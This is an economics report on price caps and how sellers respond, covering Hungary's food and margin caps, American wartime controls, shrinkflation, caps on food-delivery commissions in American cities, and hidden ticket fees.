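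The second finding, that the controlled goods were consistently available, contradicts the textbook diagram, in which a price cap causes a shortage. One likely reason is that firms had negotiated the prices and were unlikely to have agreed to sell at a loss for long. Manufacturers also had other products to sell to the same supermarkets and a reason to stay on good terms with the government. However, website data can miss local shortages, since a product can be on sale online while a particular branch has run out.

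Firms responded instead by introducing new varieties at higher prices, which widened the spread of prices within narrow categories. Suppose the government holds the price of a bottle of shampoo at 50 pesos, and its maker launches a nearly identical one with added almond oil at 65. If half the buyers switch, the average price paid rises to 57.50, although neither bottle's price has changed. A price index that follows the same products over time shows no increase.

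A new variety does less harm than a mandatory fee as long as the price-controlled product stays on sale, because shoppers can refuse the new one. Some will also like what it adds, such as almond oil. The harm is greater if the shop moves the controlled product to the bottom shelf or the maker stops producing it. In Argentina, the controlled products generally stayed on sale.

### Hungary's price caps of 2022 and 2023

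Hungary imposed its caps by decree and set them much further below cost. On 1 February 2022, the government capped the prices of sugar, wheat flour, sunflower oil, pork leg, some cuts of chicken and one type of long-life milk at their levels of 15 October 2021. Krokovay (2023) reports in *Factsheet for measure HU-2022-6/3084* that shops had to keep these goods in stock but could charge more for similar ones. The government added eggs and potatoes in November 2022 and ended the caps on 31 July 2023.

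Wholesale prices were not capped. By July 2022, a shop manager in Békés county was paying €4.28 for sunflower oil that sold for €1.76, and €1.43 for sugar that sold for about €0.70. Agroberichten Buitenland's *Small grocery stores struggling with the price cap policy in Hungary* (2022) reports that pork leg was the only capped item on which the shop did not lose money. Suppliers had begun to run short of sugar about a month earlier.

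Shops rationed the capped goods from the start. On the first day, Spar limited each customer to 10 kg of sugar or flour, 10 litres of oil and 12 litres of milk (Trade Magazin, *SPAR introduces quantitative restrictions on officially priced products*). By December 2022, other chains had tighter limits. Lidl allowed 5 kg of sugar and 3 litres of oil, and Aldi allowed only 1 litre of oil or milk and 1 kg of any other capped product (XpatLoop, *Purchase Limits on Price-Capped Food Set by Aldi & Lidl in Hungary*, 2022). A purchase limit discourages hoarding and leaves more for other customers. It also reduces the shop's losses, so a low limit does not prove that the shop was short of stock.

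The government tried to prevent this by regulating quantity as well as price. Early in 2023 it made shops double their stocks of capped goods, and it fined Spar for holding too little, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's food price cap violated EU law, CJEU rules*. Spar went to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-557/23* (2024) that Hungary could not require traders to sell farm products at a fixed price and in predetermined quantities, because this stopped them, without adequate justification, from setting prices and quantities on economic grounds.

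Shops could also recover money on close substitutes for the capped products. Balatoni's *Ársapkák és infláció*, a December 2022 analysis for Hungary's central bank, compared the prices of these substitutes with their February 2022 level. The prices of the capped products stayed at their February level.

| Capped product | Uncapped substitute | Price in early December 2022 (February = 100) |
|---|---|---|
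| Sugar | Icing sugar | 222 |
| Sugar | Honey | 160 |
| Fine wheat flour | Strudel flour | 147 |
| Sunflower oil | Lard | 215 |
| Sunflower oil | Olive oil | 135 |
| Pork leg | Pork loin | 152 |
| Chicken breast | Chicken legs | 167 |
| Chicken breast | Turkey breast | 180 |
| Long-life milk, 2.8% fat | Long-life milk, 1.5% fat | 190 |

Balatoni estimated that the caps directly lowered inflation by 1.2 percentage points and that price rises on other food added 1.2 points back. Restaurants, which had to buy even the capped ingredients at market prices, added another 0.2 to 0.4 points. On this estimate, the food caps left inflation slightly higher than it would have been without them.

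The price increases in the table do not show that the offset was complete. By July the Békés shop was paying twice the capped price for sugar, so icing sugar would have become much more expensive anyway. The two kinds of milk differ in fat content by little more than a percentage point and presumably cost about the same to produce. The gap between their prices reflects both how far the cap held down the price of one and whatever shops added to the price of the other to recover their losses.

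Farm prices explain much of the rest. In *Macroeconomic developments and policy challenges*, an OECD chapter, Pionnier reports that they rose by nearly 120% in Hungary between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, compared with less than 45% in the EU. Differences in farm prices account for almost 80% of the differences in food inflation between countries. Pionnier accepts that retail margins rose on some substitutes but finds no evidence that they rose overall.

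Hungary's competition authority, the GVH, reached a similar view after inspecting dairies and supermarket chains. GVH (2023) found that retailers had tried to reduce their losses on capped food by taking higher margins on some other products. But it examined only seven dairy products, and most retailers' accounts showed lower profits in 2022. The price of Trappista, a popular cheese, rose 161% between 2021 and 2022, yet the retailers' profit was only 6.3% of its price.

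A full offset would still have been hard to detect. The capped foods made up 2.4% of consumer spending and all food about 20%, so shops could spread the loss over more than seven times as much uncapped food. Raising uncapped food prices by about 7% on average was enough to add 1.2 points to inflation, and an increase of that size is easy to miss in a year when food inflation in Hungary peaked above 40%. The evidence supports some recovery through uncapped goods, but the fall in profits makes it doubtful that retailers recovered everything.

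### Hungary's cap on margins

After the price caps, Hungary required large food retailers to discount certain products and to stock a minimum quantity of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) found that this scheme too breached EU law. By then the government had switched to limiting markups. From March 2025, a shop's markup on 30 basic foods could not exceed its average markup in January 2025 or 10%, whichever was lower. The list later grew to 44 categories, and a separate limit of 15% applied to some household goods.

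A cap on the markup, unlike a cap on the price, lets the shop charge more when its supplier does. Under a 10% limit, a shop that buys cheese for 500 forints may charge up to 550 before tax, or up to 660 if the supplier raises its price to 600. The shop never has to sell for less than it paid, which removes the strongest reason for empty shelves. But the markup also has to cover wages, rent and electricity, and the European Commission argued that Hungary had set the limit too low to cover them, forcing foreign retailers to sell at a loss. A percentage limit also gives shops a reason to prefer expensive suppliers, since a shop can add 60 forints to cheese that costs it 600 but only 50 to cheese that costs it 500.

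Prices of the covered foods fell by an average of 19.3%, according to government figures in bne IntelliNews' *Hungary extends cap on markups until end of August*, but other prices rose. In the first week, a survey by the news site Portfolio found that 1,044 of 2,547 products had become cheaper. Debrecen Sun's *This is what the price margin cap achieved* lists some of the increases, including a brand of spaghetti that went from 599 to 849 forints and a salami from 6,999 to 9,889. Jumps of over 40% in a week may partly reflect the end of special offers, and a list of the largest increases is weak evidence of how the price of the average uncapped product changed.

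Later assessments also describe displacement without measuring it. Nikoletta Szigethy-Ambrus of the research foundation Oeconomus said in an interview for *Nagy Márton csodafegyvere még mindig elsülhet visszafelé is* (Sarkadi-Illyés, 2026) that shops made up for selling some products at a loss or a thin margin by charging more for others. Szigethy-Ambrus expected some food prices to rise when the cap ended, with poorer households feeling it most, and recommended removing the cap in stages. *Mennyit fizetünk a boltban, ha vége az árrésstopnak?* (Sándor, 2026) reported in June that the central bank no longer considered removing the cap dangerous for inflation.

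Parliament voted to abolish the markup caps on 24 November 2026, by 135 votes to 49. Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Scraps Retail Markup Caps and Mandatory Chamber Dues* (2026) quotes the finance minister, András Kármán, as saying that the caps distorted the market and that food prices were falling. The government added that retailers had often made up for the caps by raising unregulated prices, according to News.at's *Ungarn schafft Handelsspannen-Deckel für Supermärkte ab* (2026). This government had inherited the policy from its opponents, so it had little reason to defend it. News.at also puts the cost to Spar at about €30 million in 2025 and €40 million in 2026, across more than 700 products. If those figures already allow for higher prices on other goods, Spar recovered only part of what it lost.

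### American controls in the Second World War

Hungary's caps covered few products, so shops could recover revenue from uncapped ones. In the United States, the Office of Price Administration froze most retail prices in 1942, which left sellers with fewer uncontrolled products and more reason to change the controlled ones. Butchers put more fat in hamburger. Clothing makers dropped their cheap lines and kept the expensive ones, so families had to spend more on clothes even if every price was legal.

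Inspectors could check a price against a list far more easily than they could judge the quality of a shirt. The agency had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at various times, plus many thousands of part-time volunteers. Even so, one business in fifteen faced charges over illicit transactions and one in five received a warning, according to figures quoted by the Independent Institute, which opposes price controls. It also quotes the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, who noted that quality fell even in coal, fuel oil and petrol. Sellers have few ways to make such uniform goods worse, and Rockoff took the decline as a sign of how widespread evasion was.

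Official statistics missed part of the wartime rise in prices. The government's cost-of-living index rose from about 101 in January 1941 to about 129 in September 1945. A committee led by the economist Wesley Mitchell examined what the index had left out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later estimated that worse quality, the disappearance of cheap product lines and some smaller omissions would have added about 5 points to the rise. On that estimate, the true increase was about 33 points rather than 28, and the index missed roughly 15% of it. Trade unions, whose wage claims depended on the index, argued during the war that the true rise was nearly double the official one.

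Even with 5 points added, the controls may have held prices down while they lasted. In *Price and Wage Controls in Four Wartime Periods*, Rockoff (1981) observes that supporters of controls focus on the direct effect on inflation and critics on the side effects. He measured both the price effects and the size of the bureaucracy in the four periods of twentieth-century American controls, and treated his conclusions about prices as tentative.

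### How statisticians measure smaller packs

*Shrinkflation* means selling less of a product at the same price per pack. Statisticians detect it by tracking the unit price, which is the price divided by the quantity. If a 200 g bar of chocolate shrinks to 180 g and still costs 2.00, the price per 100 g rises from 1.00 to 1.11, and the statistical office records an 11% increase.

This works only if the office recognises the smaller bar as the same product. A new size often has a new barcode, so in automatically collected data the old bar seems to have left the market and a different one seems to have entered. If the office starts a new price series without comparing the two bars, the index omits the 11%. The more expensive varieties that Argentine firms launched are harder to handle, because someone has to decide how much of the price difference reflects a real difference in the product.

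The number of products that shrink does not show how much shrinking adds to prices. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 2,529 products became smaller between January 2012 and June 2017, while 614 became larger. It found no noticeable effect on overall inflation, but smaller packs added about 1.2 percentage points to inflation over the period in the group containing sugar, jam, chocolate and sweets.

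The pattern is similar in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, prices of household paper products such as toilet roll rose by about 35% between January 2019 and October 2023, and smaller packs accounted for roughly a tenth of that increase. The share was similar for snacks, whose prices rose by about 26%. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2025 that shrinking products had added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rise in consumer prices from 2019 to 2024.

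Smaller packs raise overall prices only slightly because few products shrink in any one year and people spend most of their money on things other than food. Suppose 5% of food products shrink by a tenth in a year, and food is 10% of household spending (invented numbers). Food prices then rise by about 0.56% and overall prices by less than 0.06%. A household that spends much of its income on packaged food loses more than average.

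### Legal caps and inattentive shoppers

The British and American packs shrank without any general cap on food prices, so caps cannot be the main cause of modern shrinkflation. The usual explanation is that shoppers watch prices more closely than package weights. Metin Çakır and Joseph Balagtas tested this in 2014 with purchases of ice cream in Chicago, where manufacturers had been reducing the size of their tubs. Buyers responded to a change in size only about a quarter as strongly as to a change in price. Shrinking a tub by 10% therefore loses about as many sales as raising its price by 2.5%, so a manufacturer can pass on higher costs with fewer lost sales by shrinking the tub.

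A legal cap gives manufacturers a reason to shrink packs even if every customer notices. American candy makers shrank their bars under wartime controls because they could not legally raise the price. Without a cap, a manufacturer whose customers all notice has much less to gain from shrinking a bar, because they treat a smaller bar as a more expensive one.

If a cap is causing packs to shrink, the shrinking should begin when the cap takes effect, occur mainly among capped products, and stop or reverse after the cap ends. If inattention is the cause, packs should shrink whenever ingredients become more expensive, whether or not the product is capped. Both causes can operate at once, but in a country with high inflation and a few capped products, comparing capped and uncapped packs over the same months would help separate them.

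A legislature can cap the price per kilogram instead of per packet, which removes the gain from shrinking the pack. The seller can still use cheaper ingredients, as the wartime butchers did. Where no cap exists, the problem is that shoppers may not notice a smaller pack, and governments have tried to correct that with labels.

### Unit prices and shrinkage notices

Since 1998, EU law has required shops to display the price per kilogram or litre beside the price of most packaged food, with exemptions for some small shops. The way a shop displays these unit prices affects how much shoppers save. In an American experiment that J. Edward Russo published in 1977, ordinary unit-price tags on the shelf led shoppers to save about 1% of what they spent. When the store posted a single list that ranked the brands by unit price, they saved about 3%. The list let them compare brands without walking along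 the shelf and reading small print.

Unit prices did not stop packs from shrinking. British shops had to display them throughout the years in which the Office for National Statistics counted 2,529 products that had shrunk. A unit price helps a shopper compare two products today, but it does not show that one was cheaper per gram last month. A shopper who always buys the same brand may never look at the unit price.

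Since 1 July 2024, France has required shops of more than 400 square metres to post a notice when a product shrinks and its unit price rises. The notice must stay near the product for two months and give the old and new quantities and the increase in the unit price. The shop is responsible for the notice, although the manufacturer usually decides the size. A manufacturer can also change the recipe, name and packaging along with the weight, and then argue that the smaller product is a new one.

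## Caps on food delivery commissions

A food delivery platform such as DoorDash or Uber Eats collects a commission from the restaurant and a fee from the diner on the same order, and pays a courier to deliver it. If a city caps the commission, the platform can raise the diner's fee or spend less on couriers, much as a bank can charge its account holders more when a law caps the debit-card fees that shops pay.

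### The money in one order

In *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, Sullivan (2024) uses p for the menu price, c for the diner's fee and r for the commission rate. Before tips and taxes, the diner pays p + c, the restaurant keeps (1 − r)p, and the platform collects rp + c, from which it pays the courier. Sullivan treats 30% as the usual American commission where no cap applied, because the large platforms advertised that rate for full service.

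Suppose a diner pays $36 for a delivery order, which includes $30 for the meal and a $6 fee to the platform. If the platform also charges the restaurant a 30% commission on the meal, the restaurant keeps $21 and the platform collects $15. If a city caps the commission at 15% and nothing else changes, the restaurant keeps $25.50 and the platform collects $10.50.

In principle, the cap could have no effect. If competition pushes the menu price down to $24.71, the restaurant still keeps $21. If the platform then raises its fee by $5.29, it still collects $15 and the diner still pays $36. How much the cap helps restaurants therefore depends on how far menu prices and fees adjust. The adjustment can't be exact for every order, because commissions are a percentage of the bill, while the fees that platforms raised were mostly flat amounts, which make up a larger share of a small bill.

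### The city caps and the new fees

American cities began to cap commissions in 2020, after the pandemic closed dining rooms and left restaurants dependent on delivery. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments had done so, covering about 60 million people. Nearly four fifths of the caps introduced before 2022 limited commissions to 15%, and about a fifth exempted chains. Most were temporary at first, though San Francisco, New York and Minneapolis later made theirs permanent.

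Chicago had one of the broader caps. According to the City of Chicago's *Fee Caps on Third-Party Food Delivery*, a platform could charge a restaurant no more than 10% of an order for delivery, and no more than 15% of the restaurant's monthly net sales for all services together. The 15% limit covered commissions, service fees and any other cost, so a platform could not avoid it by renaming a charge. DoorDash charged diners instead, adding a $2.50 "Chicago Fee" to each order, a name that suggested the city was responsible. On a $30 meal, cutting the commission from 30% to 15% costs the platform $4.50, and the new fee would recover a little over half of that.

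Using data from across the country, Sullivan estimated that caps raised diners' fees by about 20% at DoorDash, 13% at Grubhub and 7% at Uber Eats. The data included about 2.5 million emailed receipts, monthly lists of the restaurants on each platform, and a panel of diners who reported their restaurant purchases whether or not they had used an app. Because cities adopted caps at different times, Sullivan could compare the change in fees in capped areas with the change over the same months in areas without a cap. Other statistical methods gave increases of between 5.5% and 32%, though many of these estimates were imprecise. Fees at DoorDash rose almost immediately after a cap took effect, and had not been rising faster in those areas beforehand than in areas without a cap.

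These increases are small compared with the lost commission. In the spring of 2021, DoorDash and Uber Eats each charged diners just under $7 on a $30 order in the large cities Sullivan studied. A 20% rise in that fee brings DoorDash somewhat more than a dollar, and a 7% rise brings Uber Eats about 50 cents, while each loses $4.50 in commission. By this rough estimate, DoorDash recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost commission from diners, and Uber Eats about a tenth. The true shares may be higher, because some chains had probably negotiated commissions below 30%, so the platforms lost less on their orders.

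Under the caps, orders through the platforms fell by about 7%, while orders placed directly with restaurants rose by up to 5%. Sullivan detected no change in total restaurant spending. The share of restaurants on at least one platform rose by 3.9 percentage points. Sullivan also found some evidence that restaurants lowered their menu prices on the platforms by about 6%, much less than the 18% cut in the example above.

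### Who gained and who lost

To put a value on these changes, Sullivan modeled the industry with and without a 15% cap. In the model, platforms set commissions, and restaurants decide which platforms to join. Restaurants then set menu prices while platforms set diners' fees. Finally, each diner chooses a restaurant and a way of ordering. Sullivan estimated diners' preferences and firms' costs from the data to predict what each group would do under a different rule.

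In an earlier version of the study, *Price controls in a multi-sided market*, Sullivan (2022) reports the results as shares of the total benefit that diners and restaurants get from delivery platforms. A 15% cap raised restaurants' profits by 3.0% of that benefit, while diners lost 5.3% of it and platforms 3.9%, for a net loss of 6.2%. Diners lost about $1.77 for every dollar that restaurants gained. In the 2024 version, the net loss is 8% and diners again lose the most, particularly in dense areas with many young, unmarried or well-paid residents. Diners would have lost considerably more if the cap had not brought additional restaurants onto the platforms.

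A follow-up, *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025), found that restaurant commissions were nearly twice the level that would be best for society, while diners' fees were close to their best level. That seems to support a cap of about 15%. The two results may be consistent, because capping commissions alone moves them towards their best level but pushes diners' fees away from theirs. The 2024 study also simulated a cap on both charges and found that it could raise total welfare. But such a cap might hurt restaurants, because cheaper delivery would draw diners away from ordering direct, where the restaurant pays no commission.

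Sullivan's model treats couriers' pay as a fixed cost and leaves out the algorithms that determine which restaurants a diner sees. It therefore measures the shift in charges from restaurants to diners, but not any fall in the quality of service restaurants receive.

### Ranking and delivery range

Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang's *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (2021) compared food delivery in cities with and without commission caps. Independent restaurants in capped cities received fewer orders and less revenue through the platforms, while chains, which generally kept paying their old rates, received more. The platforms in capped cities became less likely to recommend independent restaurants and more likely to promote chains. They also raised delivery fees.

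A cap on independent restaurants' commissions can give a platform a financial reason to show chains first. Suppose an independent pays a commission of 30% and a chain has negotiated a rate of 20% (invented numbers). On a $30 order, the platform earns $9 from the independent and $6 from the chain, so it earns more by showing the independent first. A 15% cap that applies only to independents cuts the $9 to $4.50, and the platform now earns more by showing the chain first. The cap halves the independent's commission, as the city intended, but fewer diners see the restaurant in the app.

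The *Third-party food delivery services fee caps report* (2023), by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, summarises similar evidence submitted by Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University. He cited studies in which caps cut small restaurants' orders by 7% and raised chains' orders by 3.6%. Fewer orders need not mean lower profits, however. If the commission falls from 30% to 15% and orders fall by 7% at unchanged menu prices, a restaurant's revenue after commission still rises by about 13%, and it has fewer meals to cook.

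Platforms can also limit how far they deliver. In April 2021, DoorDash began offering American restaurants plans at 15%, 25% and 30%, and the cheapest came with a smaller delivery area and higher fees for diners. DoorDash sold these plans in cities without caps too, so they were not simply a response to regulation. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told DCWP that the basic plans offered outside New York were not viable because the delivery radius was so small. Cutting the radius from three miles to one removes eight ninths of the area a restaurant can serve, because the area grows with the square of the radius.

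### New York's four fees

New York capped commissions as an emergency measure in 2020 and made the caps permanent in 2021. A platform could charge a restaurant up to 15% of an order for delivery, 3% for processing the payment and 5% for everything else, or 23% in total. Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub sued. Uber argued that the law was unconstitutional because it dictated prices between businesses that had freely agreed to their contracts.

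While the case continued, the city council held a hearing in March 2023 on a bill to exempt platforms that gave restaurants marketing services, but took no further action on it that year. In its report that November, DCWP said it was too early to judge the caps' effects and made no recommendation on them. It had received only one complaint that a platform had broken the caps, over a 30-cent charge.

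The dispute ended in 2025 with a settlement. According to Uber Eats in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2026), the settlement led to the lawsuit being dismissed and a new bill on the caps moving forward. The council passed the bill on 1 May 2025, and it became law without the mayor's signature. Restaurant Business' *New York City Council votes to lift cap on delivery fees* put the new maximum at 43% of an order. On a $30 meal, that raises the most a platform can charge from $6.90 to $12.90. The 30% commission that was usual before the caps would have been $9.

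The increase comes from a change in definitions. Under the 2021 law, the 5% limit applied to all charges other than delivery and payment processing, so a platform's fee for any new restaurant service had to fit within it. New York City Council's *Local Law 79 of 2025* (2025) narrowed the 5% limit to a "basic service" of listing, search and order-taking. Any service outside the other categories became an "enhanced service", with a limit of 20%.

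| Fee | Limit per order | What the restaurant must get | What the platform can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 15% | Delivery to customers within at least one mile | Range beyond one mile |
| Basic service | 5% | A listing, orders, and a place in relevant search results | Position in those results |
| Payment processing | 3%, or the platform's own cost if higher | Processing of the payment | Little |
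| Enhanced service | 20% | Any service beyond the other three | What the service includes |

Each definition sets out what a restaurant gets for the lower price, and platforms can sell whatever it leaves out separately. For example, a platform charging the 15% fee has to deliver only within one mile of the restaurant, and Uber Eats lists "broader delivery reach" among the enhanced services that restaurants can buy.

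The law requires a platform to display a restaurant prominently by name and include it in relevant search results, but does not fix the order of those results. A restaurant listed fortieth still appears in the results, but few diners will scroll that far. The New York State Latino Restaurant Bar & Lounge Association told DCWP in May 2026 that some members doubted whether being "searchable" made them visible to nearby customers, and warned that enhanced services could become a practical necessity. In the same consultation, Uber Eats said that it does not hide restaurants on the basic plan and that ratings, reliability, photographs and diners' preferences influence placement. Neither side supplied data on how rankings differ between plans.

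Grubhub said that most small and medium-sized restaurants with existing accounts had gone back to their pre-cap contract rates, and that 15% had chosen an enhanced marketing package. Of the restaurants that joined after the change, it said two thirds had chosen enhanced marketing. Grubhub offered these figures as evidence that restaurants want more marketing, but the figures would be the same if restaurants were buying it because their competitors had. Grubhub also did not say how many of the restaurants on their old rates had asked to return to them.

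A platform may also break the limits by disguising its charges. In April 2026, the City of New York (2026) announced a settlement with the delivery app HungryPanda, which had bundled several fees into one line of the bill, frequently relabelled fees and recorded illegal overcharges as "promotion deductions". Two months later, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed that platforms keep an itemised record of every order. The record would have to describe the nature and purpose of charges for enhanced services and of "any other charge". Platforms would also have to log the straight-line distance between restaurant and diner, which would let inspectors check whether they deliver within the first mile.

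DCWP had begun a new study of the caps that spring. Its *We Want Your Feedback on the City's Fee Caps* (2026) invited comments from restaurants, platforms, couriers and diners. Under the 2025 law, the report was due by 30 September 2026 and had to cover the effects on platforms' revenue, restaurants' marketing and couriers' pay. DoorDash argued in its comment that it was too early to consider meaningful changes.

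A single cap on total fees is harder to evade by adding new fee categories. *Delivery fee cap risks shifting costs to riders, consumers* (Ko, 2026) describes three bills pending in South Korea in October 2026, one of which would cap brokerage, payment and advertising fees together at 15%. Under that bill, a platform could not recover lost brokerage fees by charging restaurants more for advertising. But Chicago's cap also limited total fees, and DoorDash moved the charge to diners.

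### Couriers and tips

In December 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) also began to enforce minimum pay for couriers, initially $17.96 an hour. The cap on restaurant commissions remained in force, so platforms had limited room to pass the cost to restaurants.

DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* compares the last quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2024. Diners' fees rose by $2.01 per delivery, to $7.55, while restaurants' fees rose by 57 cents, to $5.70. By then restaurants were paying 19.6% of the average order, below the 23% maximum, so the cap cannot fully explain why diners paid most of the increase.

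Over the same period, the average tip fell from $3.30 to 99 cents. DCWP attributes this to app redesigns that discouraged tipping. Fees and tips together fell from $8.84 to $8.54 per delivery, so diners paid slightly less on top of the meal, but more of that money went to the platform as fees instead of directly to couriers as tips. DCWP (2026) later estimated that Uber Eats and DoorDash couriers had lost more than $550 million in tips, while tips held steady on rival apps that had not changed their design.

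Couriers' hourly income including tips still rose by 84%, from $12.12 to $22.28, though some of the change reflects less double counting of people who work for several apps at once. The platforms absorbed part of the cost. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that they kept 40.5% of the fees they collected, down from 60% before the pay rule. Because paid waiting had become expensive, the platforms also limited access to work, and the hours that couriers spent logged in without a delivery fell by 82%. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes how apps that had let couriers log in at any time began to schedule shifts and temporarily lock some couriers out.

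In April 2026 the minimum pay rate rose to $22.13. DoorDash announced in *Changes to Fees for NYC Consumers* (2026) that it would raise fees by up to 50 cents an order, and it attributed the increase to the pay rule and other regulations. DoorDash has an interest in blaming regulation, but the increase applied only in New York City, which is consistent with its explanation.

### The cases for and against the caps

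Restaurants argue that they cannot afford to leave the platforms and have little power to bargain with them. The NYC Hospitality Alliance, a trade group, surveyed 431 restaurants in May 2023 and found that 76% wanted the caps to stay as they were and 24% wanted them lower. Restaurants favour lower commissions, so the survey shows how they felt about the caps but not whether the caps worked. Relay, a courier company that served restaurants directly and competed with the big platforms for their business, said that small restaurants, unlike chains, cannot negotiate discounts.

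Sullivan's study, which universities and a Canadian public research council helped to fund, gives the restaurants' argument more independent support. In the model, abolishing the platforms would raise restaurants' profits by about $29 a year per resident. Each restaurant gains by joining, largely because it takes customers from its rivals, but restaurants as a group would do better if none joined. Without the platforms, however, diners would lose about $48 a year each.

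The platforms reply that caps raise diners' fees and reduce orders, which also harms restaurants and couriers. DoorDash told DCWP in 2023 that keeping New York's caps would force it to raise fees, cutting orders by 12% a year. Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in the same consultation that the caps should be abolished because restaurant spending had recovered from the pandemic. *A Tale Of A Three-Sided Market* (Mandel and Fung, 2026) extends the warning to rules on junk fees and delivery workers' pay. Of the 85 couriers who sent comments in 2023, 81 submitted one of two form letters against the caps, and another courier said the apps were asking workers to oppose the caps.

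Independent evidence supports the platforms on the direction of these effects but not always on their size. Grubhub told DCWP that restaurants in capped markets saw orders grow by 6% in the year after the caps, against nearly 80% elsewhere. That would leave capped restaurants with about 41% fewer orders than if they had grown like the others. Sullivan compared the same areas before and after their caps and found a fall of about 7%. Capped cities were denser and more Democratic than the rest of the country, and their delivery markets may well have been growing at a different rate before the caps took effect.

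## Ticket fees and the attempts to cap them

As with a delivery order, the buyer of a concert ticket pays both a price and a fee, and different companies may collect them. The *face value* is the price that the artist and promoter set, before any fee. For popular shows it is often well below what buyers would pay, even where no law limits it. In an invented example, an arena could fill its 10,000 seats at $100 each, but the organisers charge $60. They give up $400,000, and ticketing companies and resellers can collect some of it.

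### Why organisers hold face values down

Artists usually have a say in the price, and many want ordinary fans in the hall as well as rich ones. They also depend on the same fans for merchandise and later tours, so a reputation for greed may cost them more than higher prices would earn. Empty seats spoil the atmosphere and reduce income for venues that make money from parking, food and drink. Organisers set prices months ahead, before they know how many people will want to come, and may prefer a price that is too low to one that leaves half the hall unsold.

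These pressures act as an informal cap, mainly on face value, which fans associate with the artist. They do less to limit service fees, which fans blame on the ticketing company, or the prices strangers ask on resale sites.

Not every ticket is underpriced, and brokers, the businesses that buy tickets to resell them, sometimes misjudge demand and sell at a loss. In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) estimates that Americans pay $4.9 billion a year above face value for resold tickets and save $414 million on tickets that brokers sell below it. The first amount is about twelve times the second, which suggests that underpricing is common among the tickets brokers choose to buy. Shearer directs competition policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, and wants to ban resale above face value.

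### Who receives the fee

Venues often get part of the service fee, though fans tend to blame the ticketing company for all of it. In a 2010 complaint about the merger between Ticketmaster, the dominant American ticketing company, and the concert promoter Live Nation, the Justice Department said that Ticketmaster added various fees to the face value and typically shared some of the money. According to AEG (2026), a rival promoter that also owns a ticketing company, venues receive their share in return for making Ticketmaster their only ticket seller. A venue with such a deal has little reason to look for a company with lower fees, because lower fees would reduce its income.

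Promoters and artists ordinarily earn money from a ticket's face value. Many artists receive a percentage of the face value but usually not of the service fee. Moving $5 from the face value to the fee therefore leaves the fan's total unchanged but reduces the amount the artist receives a percentage of. At an amphitheatre (a large outdoor venue) that Live Nation owns, the company is also the promoter and ticket seller, so it doesn't have to share the fee with anyone.

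Reselling a ticket adds more fees. In 2015 the resale site StubHub charged buyers 15% of the ticket price and sellers up to 15%. On a $100 ticket, the buyer paid $115 before any delivery charge, the seller received as little as $85, and StubHub kept up to $30. Ticketmaster sells tickets for both organisers and resellers, so it can charge fees twice on the same seat. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states sued Ticketmaster and Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster had let brokers get around its purchase limits. The resale fees at issue totalled $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). The companies deny liability, and neither side has asked for a trial before April 2028.

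There is also disagreement about how much of the fee reflects a lack of competition. AEG argues that ticketing costs a couple of dollars per ticket and that competition would push fees close to that level. In April 2026, however, a jury that found Live Nation and Ticketmaster liable for monopolisation put the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket. If that figure is roughly right, most of the $45 service fee that AEG gives as an example for an arena seat would remain after the monopoly ended, perhaps because venues would still want their share. The jury's figure is not settled either, because Live Nation has asked the judge to exclude the testimony of the states' damages expert.

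### The StubHub experiment

In August 2015, StubHub tested how much more a fee brings in when buyers see it late. Since January 2014, the site had shown the full price of every ticket from the start. It randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see only the seller's price until checkout, where the fee of about 15% appeared. The other half still saw the full price throughout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the behaviour of several million visitors, and the final version appeared in *Marketing Science* (Blake and colleagues, 2021).

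| Outcome over the ten days of the test | Change when the fee appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Visitors who bought at least once | +14.1% |
| Seats bought per visitor | +11.4% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Average price per seat | +5.7% |

Most of the additional revenue came from people who would otherwise have bought nothing, and the rest from people who chose more expensive seats. StubHub charged a percentage fee, so hiding it lowered the displayed price of better seats by more dollars. Moving from a $100 seat to a $200 seat cost a buyer $115 with the fee, but the prices shown before checkout differed by only $100. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to choose rows A to D, the closest to the stage.

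Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the revenue increase to these upgrades. The true share is probably higher, because the hidden fee also drew in buyers who cared less about the event and chose cheaper seats. These buyers lowered the average price in their group, which hid some of the upgrading by other buyers.

Click records show that about 28% of visitors who had not yet seen the fee clicked on a ticket, compared with 24% of those who saw full prices. Among visitors who reached the final step, 19% completed the purchase after the fee appeared, compared with 33% when the price had not changed. The first group still bought more overall, so its members must also have been much more likely to continue from a ticket's own page to checkout. After reaching checkout, fewer than a quarter of them went back to look for something cheaper.

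Experience helped buyers only a little. Showing the fee late raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times, against about 22% among new visitors. On 1 September StubHub began showing fees late to everyone. Over the next three months, buyers who had seen late fees during the test spent about as much as those seeing them for the first time, so the earlier experience did not seem to help people allow for the fees.

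StubHub's 21% gain could be much larger than the gain for the whole ticket market. Ticketmaster and other sites added their fees at checkout in 2015, so StubHub's full prices looked high by comparison, and some visitors who saw those prices may have bought similar seats elsewhere. This also helps explain why StubHub stopped showing full prices.

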